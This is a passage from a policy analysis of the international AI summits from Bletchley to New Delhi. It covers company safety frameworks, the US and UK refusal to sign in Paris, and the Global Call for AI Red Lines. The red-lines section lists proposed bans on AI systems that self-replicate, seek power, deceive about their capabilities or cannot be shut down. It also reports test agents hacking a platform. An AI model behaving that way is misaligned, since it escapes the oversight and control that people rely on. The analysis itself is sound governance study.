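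In August 2024 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined three such frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine more companies had published one by March 2025, the month after the Paris summit, when a new edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) appeared. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve. Some of the nine might have published anyway, but the timing suggests that the deadline led companies to publish and that the pressure went away once it had passed.

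Four more organisations had joined the commitments by then, bringing the total to twenty. Eight of the twenty are missing from METR's December 2025 count, so by METR's standard they cannot have met the February deadline. Two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, had published other documents, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other six are Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax. Mistral is the best-known AI developer in France, which hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due.

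Not every published framework included what Seoul had asked for. By METR's reading in December 2025, nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Fewer than half of the twenty signatories had therefore said publicly when they would stop developing a model. The count of capability thresholds may slightly understate compliance, because the Seoul text allows a company to define its thresholds by estimates of risk instead.

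Companies also set different thresholds. OpenAI's "high" level for biological and chemical danger begins when a model gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Google DeepMind looks for additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's "high" level, one of four, covers meaningful help to someone with, for example, a scientific or technical education who wants to make a known weapon. A model could plausibly cross one company's threshold while staying below another's, which shared government thresholds would have prevented.

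Lawmakers and regulators have since adopted the companies' method. METR cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories define measurable tiers of risk for their own models. It also cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Both carry more legal weight than the Seoul commitments they build on, but developers still decide where the thresholds lie.

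### From safety to action in Paris

France and India chaired the Paris summit together, and people from more than 100 countries attended, compared with 28 countries at Bletchley. The French foreign ministry had announced that companies "of all sizes", researchers, non-governmental organisations and artists would join the heads of state (France Diplomatie, *AI Action Summit*, 2025). The agenda also widened to include AI's energy use, which participants discussed for the first time at a summit. They welcomed a new observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency and planned a network of observatories to study the effects of AI on jobs.

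The French case for this change starts from the fact that most countries have no company that can build a frontier model. Their governments may care more about whether their own citizens will have access to AI at all than about whether a model in California could deceive its testers. The Paris signatories wrote of the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" and of helping developing countries to build their own capacity. These aims had some funding and organisation behind them. Nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Germany, were founding members of a platform for "public interest AI" meant to support shared data, open models and computing power.

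France also did not present the change as a break with the earlier summits. The signatories described trust and safety as conditions for benefiting from AI. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) says that the text "builds on the work of the Bletchley and Seoul Summit Declarations". This somewhat overstates the connection, since the passage on those summits only praises them and refers to their voluntary commitments.

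France also had a commercial aim. It announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in its AI sector over the next few years, and CSIS judged that France's approach made consensus much more difficult but helped it attract that investment. In a speech that suited this aim, President Emmanuel Macron promised simpler rules and faster approval for data centres, citing the quick rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral as a model. A host courting investors has a reason to leave catastrophic risks out of the closing text, although France may also have sincerely wanted a broader agenda.

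The treatment of the International AI Safety Report is a good indication of how far priorities had moved. The report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, surveys the scientific evidence on the risks of advanced AI. The governments in Seoul had noted an interim version, promised to support further reports and looked forward to the final one "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". It appeared on time, in January 2025, but the Paris statement does not mention it. Instead, the signatories reaffirmed that they would help to start the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created six months later. Governments had already agreed on both in an earlier UN text, the Global Digital Compact, so the Paris statement contributed only a little to their creation.

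Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and argued that governments needed to act with more focus and urgency because the technology was advancing so quickly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged governments not to sign the statement.

The critics' description of the text is accurate. The Paris text omitted the two named dangers and the deadline that governments had agreed to in Seoul. France may not have been able to get a stronger text agreed by everyone. The Trump administration, which had taken office three weeks earlier, refused even this version as too restrictive, while a British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Changes that satisfied London would probably have made the text even less acceptable to Washington. But France could have published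 a stronger text for the governments that wanted one, just as the Seoul summit had produced separate texts for leaders and ministers.

### New Delhi's voluntary frameworks

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South, and its declaration starts from the problems of countries that lack computing power, reliable internet and trained workers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the declaration "has not abandoned" the earlier summits' concerns but has made them secondary to the question of "who gets to participate in AI at all". As in Paris, investment also drew headlines, and Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a "$200 billion boost" alongside the text.

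Each of the New Delhi declaration's seven parts introduces at least one initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, and a network of institutions that use AI in science. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The governments "take note of" most of the initiatives without promising to join them. None of the four summit declarations is binding, but the New Delhi text emphasizes this more than the others.

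Hindustan Times based its milder judgement on the part called "Secure and Trusted AI", which recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". One sentence in that part closely resembles one from Bletchley in 2023, but no longer mentions risk or urgency. At Bletchley the governments affirmed that it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks". In New Delhi they noted that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects".

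Negotiators had almost finished the text before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials circulated to EU governments on 10 February, with blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries. Apart from those blanks and small grammar and spelling corrections, it matches the declaration India published.

About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026), and roughly three-quarters of them had endorsed the declaration by the end of the month. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed that the "entire world" had endorsed his prime minister's vision. Russia, Iran and Cuba endorsed a declaration for the first time in the series. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused in Paris, also endorsed this one.

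### China's signatures

China signed at Bletchley, in Paris and in New Delhi, but not in Seoul. Ritchie and colleagues credit Britain with the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. In Seoul, China took part in the ministers' meeting but, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), was not part of the agreement. It was also outside the smaller group of leaders at both Bletchley and Seoul.

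China signed every broad text except the only one with thresholds. This might mean that China objects to thresholds. If so, its objection would be important evidence, because only a few countries have companies that thresholds would affect.

China may have had other reasons for not signing the Seoul ministerial statement. The statement followed directly from a declaration that ten countries and the EU had signed the day before, and China may not have wanted to endorse it after being excluded from that first session. Ireland, which is not generally thought to oppose limits on AI, also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul. The British government, which had an interest in giving a positive account, said that China had "engaged" in the discussions on safety and that it looked forward to more engagement. A Chinese company, Zhipu, accepted the stricter commitments for developers, although it had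 not published a framework by December 2025.

China's record therefore supports the fairly weak conclusion that it endorses general texts when the group is broad and includes China. The summits don't show how it would respond to a specific limit, because the only test was a statement that other countries had largely prepared.

### Whether wider membership cost the texts their content

The number of signatory countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 89 for New Delhi, while the declarations' content about danger shrank. The hosts may have cut this content to gain signatories. No published study compares successive drafts of all four declarations, which could settle the question, but the lists of signatories allow a partial test.

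The list of Paris signatories does not support the idea that the summit gave up language on severe risks in exchange for more signatures. Of the 58 countries on the list, 36 had not signed at Bletchley, and 21 of these were EU member states. The EU had signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts in its own name and had adopted a binding law on AI in 2024, so a paragraph about severe risks is unlikely to have driven its members away. Only 15 new signatories were from outside the EU, including Cambodia, Norway, Senegal and the Vatican. Two of the 15, Mexico and New Zealand, had already accepted the Seoul statement with its thresholds.

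Six Bletchley signatories did not sign the Paris declaration: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. A missing signature does not prove a refusal, but the United Kingdom and the United States are known to have refused, and both matter a great deal for frontier AI. Many of the governments that signed in Paris but not at Bletchley would probably have accepted a stronger text, while the United States, which has most of the leading developers, rejected even the weaker one. France's choice of agenda, and perhaps a failed attempt to keep US support, explain the text better than the number of countries invited does.

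It is more plausible that safety commitments were traded for wider support in New Delhi. Of the 28 original Bletchley countries, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the declaration, and the United States and Iran both did so despite their hostility to each other. A text with thresholds for severe risk would probably have lost some of the countries that endorsed it. But India had wanted to talk about access and development from the beginning, so its priorities as host could have produced much the same text for a smaller group. The draft of 10 February was already a "revised" one, so evidence of any bargaining over safety would have to come from earlier versions.

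Seoul was an exception to the trade-off between the number of signatories and the strength of the text. Its ministerial statement, issued six months after the Bletchley declaration, was more demanding and had almost as many signatories. South Korea and Britain achieved both partly because they invited a moderate number of governments, most of which had already agreed to the Bletchley language.

### Proposals to build on the summits

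Some researchers hoped the summits would grow into a permanent institution. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The government institutes that test AI models would first run joint evaluations and strengthen their network. Governments would then use the summits to develop safeguards, and the agency would begin to monitor whether states complied. Trial audits and inspections of data centres would follow.

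States would need a reason to submit to this, and Belfield proposed access to advanced computer chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of these chips, and at many steps in the supply chain only one to three companies can do the work. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Unlike signing a declaration, joining would then place a real burden on a state that wanted to avoid oversight. Belfield acknowledged that the scheme would make much less sense if developers found ways to build frontier models with less computing power or with chips spread across many sites.

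He wrote in September 2024, between Seoul and Paris, and expected the first steps to create pressure for more. So far, later declarations have instead omitted earlier plans. The Seoul ministers planned for their safety institutes to share test data and develop common testing guidelines, but the Paris and New Delhi texts do not mention safety institutes. Summits have continued no more than about a year apart, as he expected, but regular meetings did not sustain the work on thresholds when the next host had other interests.

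A much smaller reform would address that failure directly. Hosts currently have no duty to report on past promises, but each could be required to publish, before its summit, an account of what governments had done about the promises made at the last one. France would then have had to report in February 2025 on the threshold proposals due that month.

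## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris statement on 11 February 2025. Many news reports treated the two decisions as one event, but only the United Kingdom gave an official reason. Observers have had to infer Washington's motives from a speech and the accounts of unnamed officials. London gave its reason the same day and was still using the same words five months later, but its ministers did not say which sentences of the statement they would have changed.

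### Vance's speech

US Vice-President JD Vance addressed the summit that morning. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), shows that he spoke for about fifteen minutes without mentioning the statement or the decision not to sign it. The speech is good evidence of how the Trump administration saw limits on AI, but it does not directly explain the refusal.

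Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His four main points were that the United States would remain the world's leading supplier of AI, that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", that American systems would stay free of ideological bias, and that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them.

His case against regulation was partly about growth. He compared AI to the steam engine and argued that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. He also said that the most aggressive demands for rules often come from companies that already dominate the market, and that politicians should ask whether a safety rule benefits the public or the incumbent. This worry is reasonable for rules that cost every developer the same, because a large company can absorb the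 expense more easily than a start-up. It is weaker for a rule that covers only frontier models, because most of the companies able to build those models are incumbents, although such a rule could still hinder a newcomer trying to catch up.

Vance criticized two European laws by name, neither of which is mainly about AI. He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act because it makes American companies police "so-called misinformation", and to its data protection law, the GDPR, because of what it costs smaller firms. He added that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. An administration that resents these laws would presumably also resent an international body with power over American AI developers. But Vance also said that trust between countries required "international regulatory regimes" that fostered AI rather than strangling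 it.

He said that the United States had every component of the technology, from chip design to applications, and that his administration would make sure the most powerful systems were built there with American chips. He invited other countries to become partners and to copy the American approach to regulation if it suited them. A government that believes it is ahead and values its lead has more to lose from a general slowdown than most of the governments at the summit did.

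Vance then warned against working with authoritarian states, some of which he said had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He said the United States would protect its AI and chips from theft and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He told the other governments that a partnership with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He mentioned subsidized exports of surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, though he did not name China.

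So the administration favoured restrictions on which countries could obtain the most advanced AI technology, but opposed rules on what American companies could build or release. Vance said little about the dangers of the systems themselves. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", but said near the end of the speech that his argument did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window". On a generous reading, he ranked safety well below growth and rivalry with China but did not reject it as a subject for governments.

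### What the Americans reportedly objected to

According to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, the United States declined to give its reasons for refusing to sign. Some explanations come from people close to the negotiation, and journalists and analysts inferred others from the text and the administration's known opinions.

Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* cites an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks and said that language around multilateralism had put the Americans off. The statement's priorities included stronger international cooperation to promote "co-ordination in international governance". The Times, in a report reposted by Storyfa, says that the Americans had pushed to remove phrases about inclusive and ethical AI, sustainability and "international frameworks".

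Several publications linked the American refusal to the statement's language. Before the summit closed, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft and questioned whether the Trump administration would sign a text that emphasised "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". Afterwards, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, said there was wide speculation about the role of this language. CSIS wrote only that the United States "reportedly" disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and the focus on multilateralism. PYMNTS, a business news site, gave a different reason, citing a source close to the organisers who had expected the Americans to refuse because they resisted strict regulation.

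Objections to the statement's wording probably explain the refusal to sign. Transformer raised the problem before anyone knew the outcome, and the disputed phrases appear in the statement. Still, an official from a signatory country has some interest in describing the Americans as hostile to cooperation, and several later accounts may rest on the same few conversations. Opposition to strict regulation fits Vance's speech well, but it explains the refusal poorly because the Paris statement regulates nothing.

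None of the reported objections was to a limit on AI. A government can dislike the word "sustainable" and still agree that no AI system should have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The objection to multilateralism is more relevant, because governments would have to negotiate any international limit together and then accept some outside scrutiny. But the United States might accept a particular agreement whose terms suited it, even though it declined to praise international cooperation in general.

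The United States may also have refused to sign because China signed, though no account from the negotiation gives this as a reason. DW (2025) contrasted the absence of the United States and the United Kingdom with China's support for the statement, and Vance had just warned the audience about authoritarian partners. But a year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside China, Russia and Iran, so it cannot have had a general rule against joining its rivals in a statement.

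### The British explanation

The British government said that it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". A spokesperson gave reporters this explanation on the day. Lord Vallance, then a minister in the science and technology department, repeated it in a written answer of 26 February, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Twycross (2025), a letter from another minister to a member of the House of Lords, used the same words on 24 July.

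Twycross says that Britain signed other agreements at the Paris summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, though the letter does not give their titles. A government spokesperson said the same at the time, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

Both complaints describe real weaknesses in the statement. It gave no government a specific task in governing AI, and it dropped the dangers named in Seoul, including help with chemical or biological weapons, which is plainly a matter of national security. Britain had already accepted two summit texts that, like the Paris statement, left out military AI. It could still consistently want more about security, because a terrorist group using a commercial model would not fall under military AI.

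It is much less clear what the government wanted instead. When Vallance was asked in February whether ministers would suggest amendments, he named none. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked him which words the government had wanted removed. He offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025), then turned to the achievements of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with.

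Other remarks from London suggest that the government objected to what the text said as well as to what it left out. The prime minister's office told reporters that it "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Vance also used the word "opportunity", which does not appear in the two official complaints. The minister responsible for AI spoke of areas of the agreement "that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). PYMNTS cites a British government source who was concerned about specific language that Britain could not amend. Unique Tokens quotes a person close to the government who called the wording "too restrictive", which is nearly the reverse of the public explanation.

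These accounts can both be true, since a text can be too vague about security and too insistent on something else, such as the form of international governance. But the published reason mentions only the vagueness about security, an objection that makes Britain look more ambitious than the governments that signed. The unnamed source had less reason to flatter the government, though outsiders can't tell how much that person knew about the decision.

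### Whether London followed Washington

Some suspected that Britain had followed the United States before the British government explained its decision. Early that afternoon, LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported that the UK was "said to have followed the US" and mentioned earlier reports that Britain would refuse to sign after the Americans had raised concerns about the wording. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas wrote that "strategic alignment with the US" appeared to be one of Britain's motives.

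A spokesman for the British prime minister said the decision not to sign "isn't about the US" and described it as a matter of Britain's own national interest. The next morning the minister Alex Norris also denied that Britain was simply following the Americans, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025). These denials are close to worthless as evidence, because a government that had followed Washington would have said the same thing.

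Britain's conduct at the summit is more informative, because it signed an agreement on sustainability, which was reportedly among the subjects the Americans wanted out of the main text. This counts against the idea that Britain had adopted the American objections as its own. Britain could still have declined to sign the main text to avoid leaving the United States isolated on the document that would get the most press attention, while signing lesser agreements as it pleased.

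Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CSIS saw this as part of a general retreat from AI safety, and reported rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon drop the word "safety" too. The new name sounds closer to Vance's priorities, but it is equally close to the government's own complaint that the Paris statement neglected national security. The renaming therefore does little to show whether Britain was following the United States or had decided for its own reasons to concentrate on security threats. It also doesn't show whether the institute went on testing models for the same dangers. Ministers said that the institute's work had continued, and they repeatedly cited that work when defending the refusal to sign.

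Critics of the decision mostly addressed its effects. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact warned in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. Full Fact had more reason than most safety groups to value the text, because it works on misinformation, the one kind of risk the Paris signatories had promised to address. In the House of Lords in April, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked whether a government that had hosted Bletchley and signed in Seoul was now "going backwards". Vallance replied that it was "most certainly not" (Parallel Parliament).

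Some analysts took the opposite view. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that Britain's refusal to sign, together with its continued spending on the institute, could be read as a willingness to defend what Bletchley had begun. On this reading, Britain thought the statement fell short of the summit series it had founded. The government never said so this bluntly, perhaps because it also wanted to remain, in Vallance's words, "a very close partner to France".

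By refusing to sign, Britain risked offending the French president and drew criticism at home from groups whose support the government normally wanted. Governments do not usually accept such consequences without a reason, so the refusal probably reflects a fairly strong preference. The consequences do not show what that preference was, since Britain would have faced the same ones whether it wanted to please Washington or to hold out for a better text.

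### What refusing this text can prove

It is doubtful that opponents of limits on AI were more likely than supporters to refuse to sign the Paris statement. The statement contained no prohibition and no risk threshold, so opponents had little to fear from it, and supporters had some reason to want it to fail. A refusal in Paris is therefore probably weaker evidence of opposition to limits than a refusal in the worked example, where opponents were more likely than supporters to refuse.

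Some of the strongest advocates of limits wanted governments not to sign. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute opposed signing because it found the text extremely vague and lacking in ambition. Its co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration" in an opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025). He wrote that the British reason for refusing seemed to be the opposite of the American one, and that it was more sensible. If supporters and opponents of limits were about equally likely to refuse, a refusal alone should not change an observer's estimate of whether a government supports limits.

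Vance's speech reveals more about American policy than the refusal to sign does. The second-highest official in the US government argued openly, before foreign leaders, against regulating American developers. An observer who heard the speech but didn't know about the refusal would have reached nearly the same conclusion about American policy. The refusal also shows that the administration was prepared to offend its host over a text with no legal force, which suggests that it took even symbolic language about international governance seriously.

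The evidence for the British explanation has to come from the government's conduct, which is mixed. Twycross wrote that ministers were "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but Britain still has no law on frontier AI. It evidently sought changes to the Paris statement, but whether it wanted firmer commitments or fewer of them is unknown. The best support for its explanation so far is that it signed the Paris Call in November 2026, because that text addresses the security questions London had found missing from the Paris statement. But Britain signed the Call 21 months after the summit, when the dangers of frontier models were much more prominent, so the signature is only indirect evidence of what ministers wanted in February 2025.

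### Both countries' endorsement in New Delhi

A year after Paris, both governments endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit. The series offers no better comparison, because neither country had changed leaders, and the two declarations were non-binding and had many of the same signatories.

Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, the text changed more than American policy did. The New Delhi declaration, with its voluntary initiatives and its preference for policies that enable innovation, was close to what Vance had asked for in Paris. American policy had not moved towards international control, and in speeches at the UN in September 2025, American officials rejected global governance of AI. The US signature on the New Delhi declaration is therefore best understood as approval of a text that required nothing the administration opposed.

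The US administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is largely about widening access to AI in poorer countries, so it apparently had no objection to sharing the benefits of AI. In Paris, it more likely objected to the statement's language on diversity and sustainability, or to the prominence the statement gave to international governance and the planned UN bodies.

Britain's signature on the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with the reasons ministers had given for not signing in Paris. They had said that the Paris statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. By those standards, Britain had more reason to reject the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about danger. The endorsement was not an oversight, since Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had travelled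 to the summit.

Britain and the United States both refused to sign in Paris and both signed in New Delhi, which is weak evidence that Britain follows American decisions. Two matching decisions are a small sample, and most of the nearly 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text are not suspected of following the United States. Britain may have objected in Paris to particular phrases that the Indian text did not repeat, as the unnamed sources implied. It may also have concluded that being one of two prominent absentees did more harm than signing a bland declaration would. Either would explain both decisions without American influence.

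British policy on international bodies still differed from the American position in June 2026. That month a minister told the House of Lords that the UK was working on AI through the summit series, the G7, the United Nations and partnerships with other countries' security institutes, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government would have had little reason to mention the UN if it had refused to sign the Paris statement out of sympathy with Washington's dislike of multilateralism.

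## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and its reception by governments

The four summit declarations contain no prohibitions, and the best-known demand for them has come from outside government. Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, urging states to agree on international bans by the end of 2026. Its evidence about governments comes mainly from officials' responses to it and from the older agreements it cites as proof that states already accept some red lines.

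### A scientists' dialogue and a French consultation

In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior researchers from China and Western countries, issued an influential early list of red lines in a statement from Beijing. According to *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025), the list covered AI systems that copy themselves autonomously, seek power, help to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out harmful cyberattacks or deceive people about their own capabilities. All five concern the behaviour of AI systems; the Global Call added limits on uses of AI, such as mass surveillance.

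Supporters of the Call also appeal to public opinion, which France had gathered before the Paris summit. From 16 September to 4 November 2024, the consultation platform Make.org asked people for ideas on "shaping AI to serve the public good", and 11,661 participants cast 121,325 votes on one another's proposals. The results report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), reports 575 proposals, of which the organisers accepted 502. (The consultation's results page gives 649.) Analysts classed a proposal as popular if more than 60% of votes were in favour, and as controversial if its support was lower and more than 15% of votes were against. After dropping borderline cases, they grouped the rest into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

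The participants favoured limits on AI but were divided over a general ban, and "Stop the use of AI" was among the controversial ideas. Popular ideas included keeping AI under human control, harmonising its governance worldwide and restricting it to certain uses and sectors, but none was a list of international prohibitions. The results are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world because the participants chose to take part and several popular proposals asked for European rules.

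In parallel, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, consulted more than 200 experts on five continents. The experts agreed on five priority areas, ranging from education to the environment. The closest they came to red lines was a request for "clear thresholds for oversight" and a report card on companies' commitments.

Red lines came first only in a smaller survey, which Jeanmaire and colleagues ran after the summit. At a side event in Paris on 11 February 2025, 61 participants proposed ways to fill gaps in AI governance, and the organisers condensed these into ten options. Forty-four civil-society organisations ranked the options between 15 and 25 February, with ten points going to each organisation's first choice, nine to its second, and so on. Legally binding red lines came top, averaging 7.25 points, ahead of independent audits (6.52) and plans for managing a crisis (5.98).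 Holding regular AI summits came last with 3.16.

If every organisation had ranked an option fourth, it would have scored 7, so support for red lines was broad but not overwhelming. Jeanmaire and colleagues describe the sample as modest and do not claim that it represents civil society as a whole. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the essay on the OECD site, attributes the demand for "clear and enforceable red lines" to thousands of citizens and experts as well as to this survey, but the published results support that description only for the 44 organisations.

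The Future Society, which had helped run the survey, organised the Call with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley.

### The launch and the deadline

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes red lines as the subject of her address. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), she argued that cooperation is "the only rational way to pursue national interests" against irreversible threats that cross borders. Ressa did not speak for any state, so her speech shows that the UN gave the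 idea a prominent platform but not that its members agreed to it.

The organisers presented the Call again three days later, at an event on AI safety at UN headquarters. Ministers or officials from Finland, South Korea, Singapore and India gave opening remarks. According to Communications of the ACM, they spoke about human rights law, public trust, safety research and access to technology, while the researchers argued for red lines. American officials, speaking elsewhere at the UN that week, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

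The appeal is a few paragraphs long. Its signatories warn that AI could soon "far surpass human capabilities" and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. They urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that these are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". That gave governments about 15 months to choose the prohibitions, define them, and set up a way to enforce them. By comparison, the treaty banning nuclear weapons took three and a half years to enter into force after states adopted its text.

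The organisers' plan is more modest than the appeal. In the FAQ on its website, the Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes that by the end of 2026 governments either start a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or issue a joint ministerial statement that launches negotiations for a treaty. The CIVICUS Lens interview *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* gives the same goal. Governments could therefore complete the plan by December 2026 without any prohibition being in force.

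In preparation, a group of willing countries was supposed to raise red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), and the UN's new Scientific Panel was supposed to describe which ones were technically clear and verifiable. Governments would endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and an outcome document from the Global Dialogue in July would summarize a wider list. The New Delhi step failed, since the summit's declaration contained no prohibitions and did not mention risk.

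### Ten examples and no official list

The Call's website gives ten examples of possible red lines, six on uses and four on behaviours.

| Example | Type | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Use | Letting AI make launch decisions or other critical command decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | Use | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and accountability |
| Mass surveillance | Use | AI for mass surveillance or social scoring |
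| Impersonation | Use | Systems that make users believe they are dealing with a human |
| Children's safety | Use | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
| Mass persuasion | Use | Manipulating large populations with persuasion above the level of human experts |
| Cyberattacks | Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
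| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying systems that help to develop them |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorization |
| Termination | Behaviour | Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them |

Some of these examples are much closer to usable rules than others. A regulator can recognize child sexual abuse material, and many countries already forbid it. The example on cyberattacks depends on what "uncontrolled" means. *UN rights chief warns AI could pose existential threat* (Farge, 2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked an open-source platform in July 2026. The agents were undergoing a test and OpenAI had not released them, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the company would have broken the proposed rule.

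The organisers also say that companies have begun to put behaviour red lines into practice. They quote OpenAI's policy for models with critical cyber capabilities, under which the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a risk threshold rather than a red line, since OpenAI may resume work once it has specified those safeguards.

The ten examples are only illustrations, because the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Scientists and diplomats are supposed to define them together. Leaving the list open lets people with different priorities sign the same appeal, such as Ressa, who may care most about disinformation, and a biologist, who may care most about pandemics. Experts in each field can also write better rules than a general campaign could. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example,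 has begun to list ways people could misuse AI to make such weapons. And if governments choose the red lines themselves, they will find it harder to object later that somebody else imposed them.

Support for "red lines" in general is weak evidence that a government would accept any particular one. A government that wants no restriction on its military, or that uses AI to watch its citizens, can praise the idea while thinking of child protection or bioweapons. The campaign against landmines, by contrast, named one weapon, so governments had to say whether they would give it up.

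Leaving the list open was probably right for the launch, when the aim was to gather prominent names. It became a weakness within months, because governments could hardly endorse the first red lines in New Delhi without a text from the campaign. The organisers could have published draft wording for one or two of the easier examples, such as self-replication. Governments could then have accepted, amended or rejected it, and any of those responses would have been more informative than general approval.

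### How enforcement would work

The Global Call proposes three levels of enforcement. States would first sign a treaty, so that a company could not escape the rules by moving abroad. Each state would then write the prohibitions into its own law and create a regulator to license advanced AI systems, audit them and punish violations. Finally, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would write common procedures for these audits and check independently that companies and countries complied.

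The penalties in this design apply to developers. The organisers do not explain what would happen to a state that joined the treaty but failed to enforce it, or why a state with a large AI industry would join. Belfield tried to solve this problem by proposing to reserve advanced chips for countries that met common standards.

The organisers suggest that the international network of government AI safety institutes could do some of the checking. These institutes have relevant skills, but few have the authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a survey of rules in places without their own frontier developer, found that almost none of the AI evaluation bodies there had the power to act on their results. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The institutes would need new legal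 powers from their governments to enforce anything.

### Whether UNESCO's members have already banned mass surveillance

The campaigners argue that governments could build on red lines for AI that "already exist". One of their main examples is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. The Global Call for AI Red Lines website describes a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their general behaviour) as "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states".

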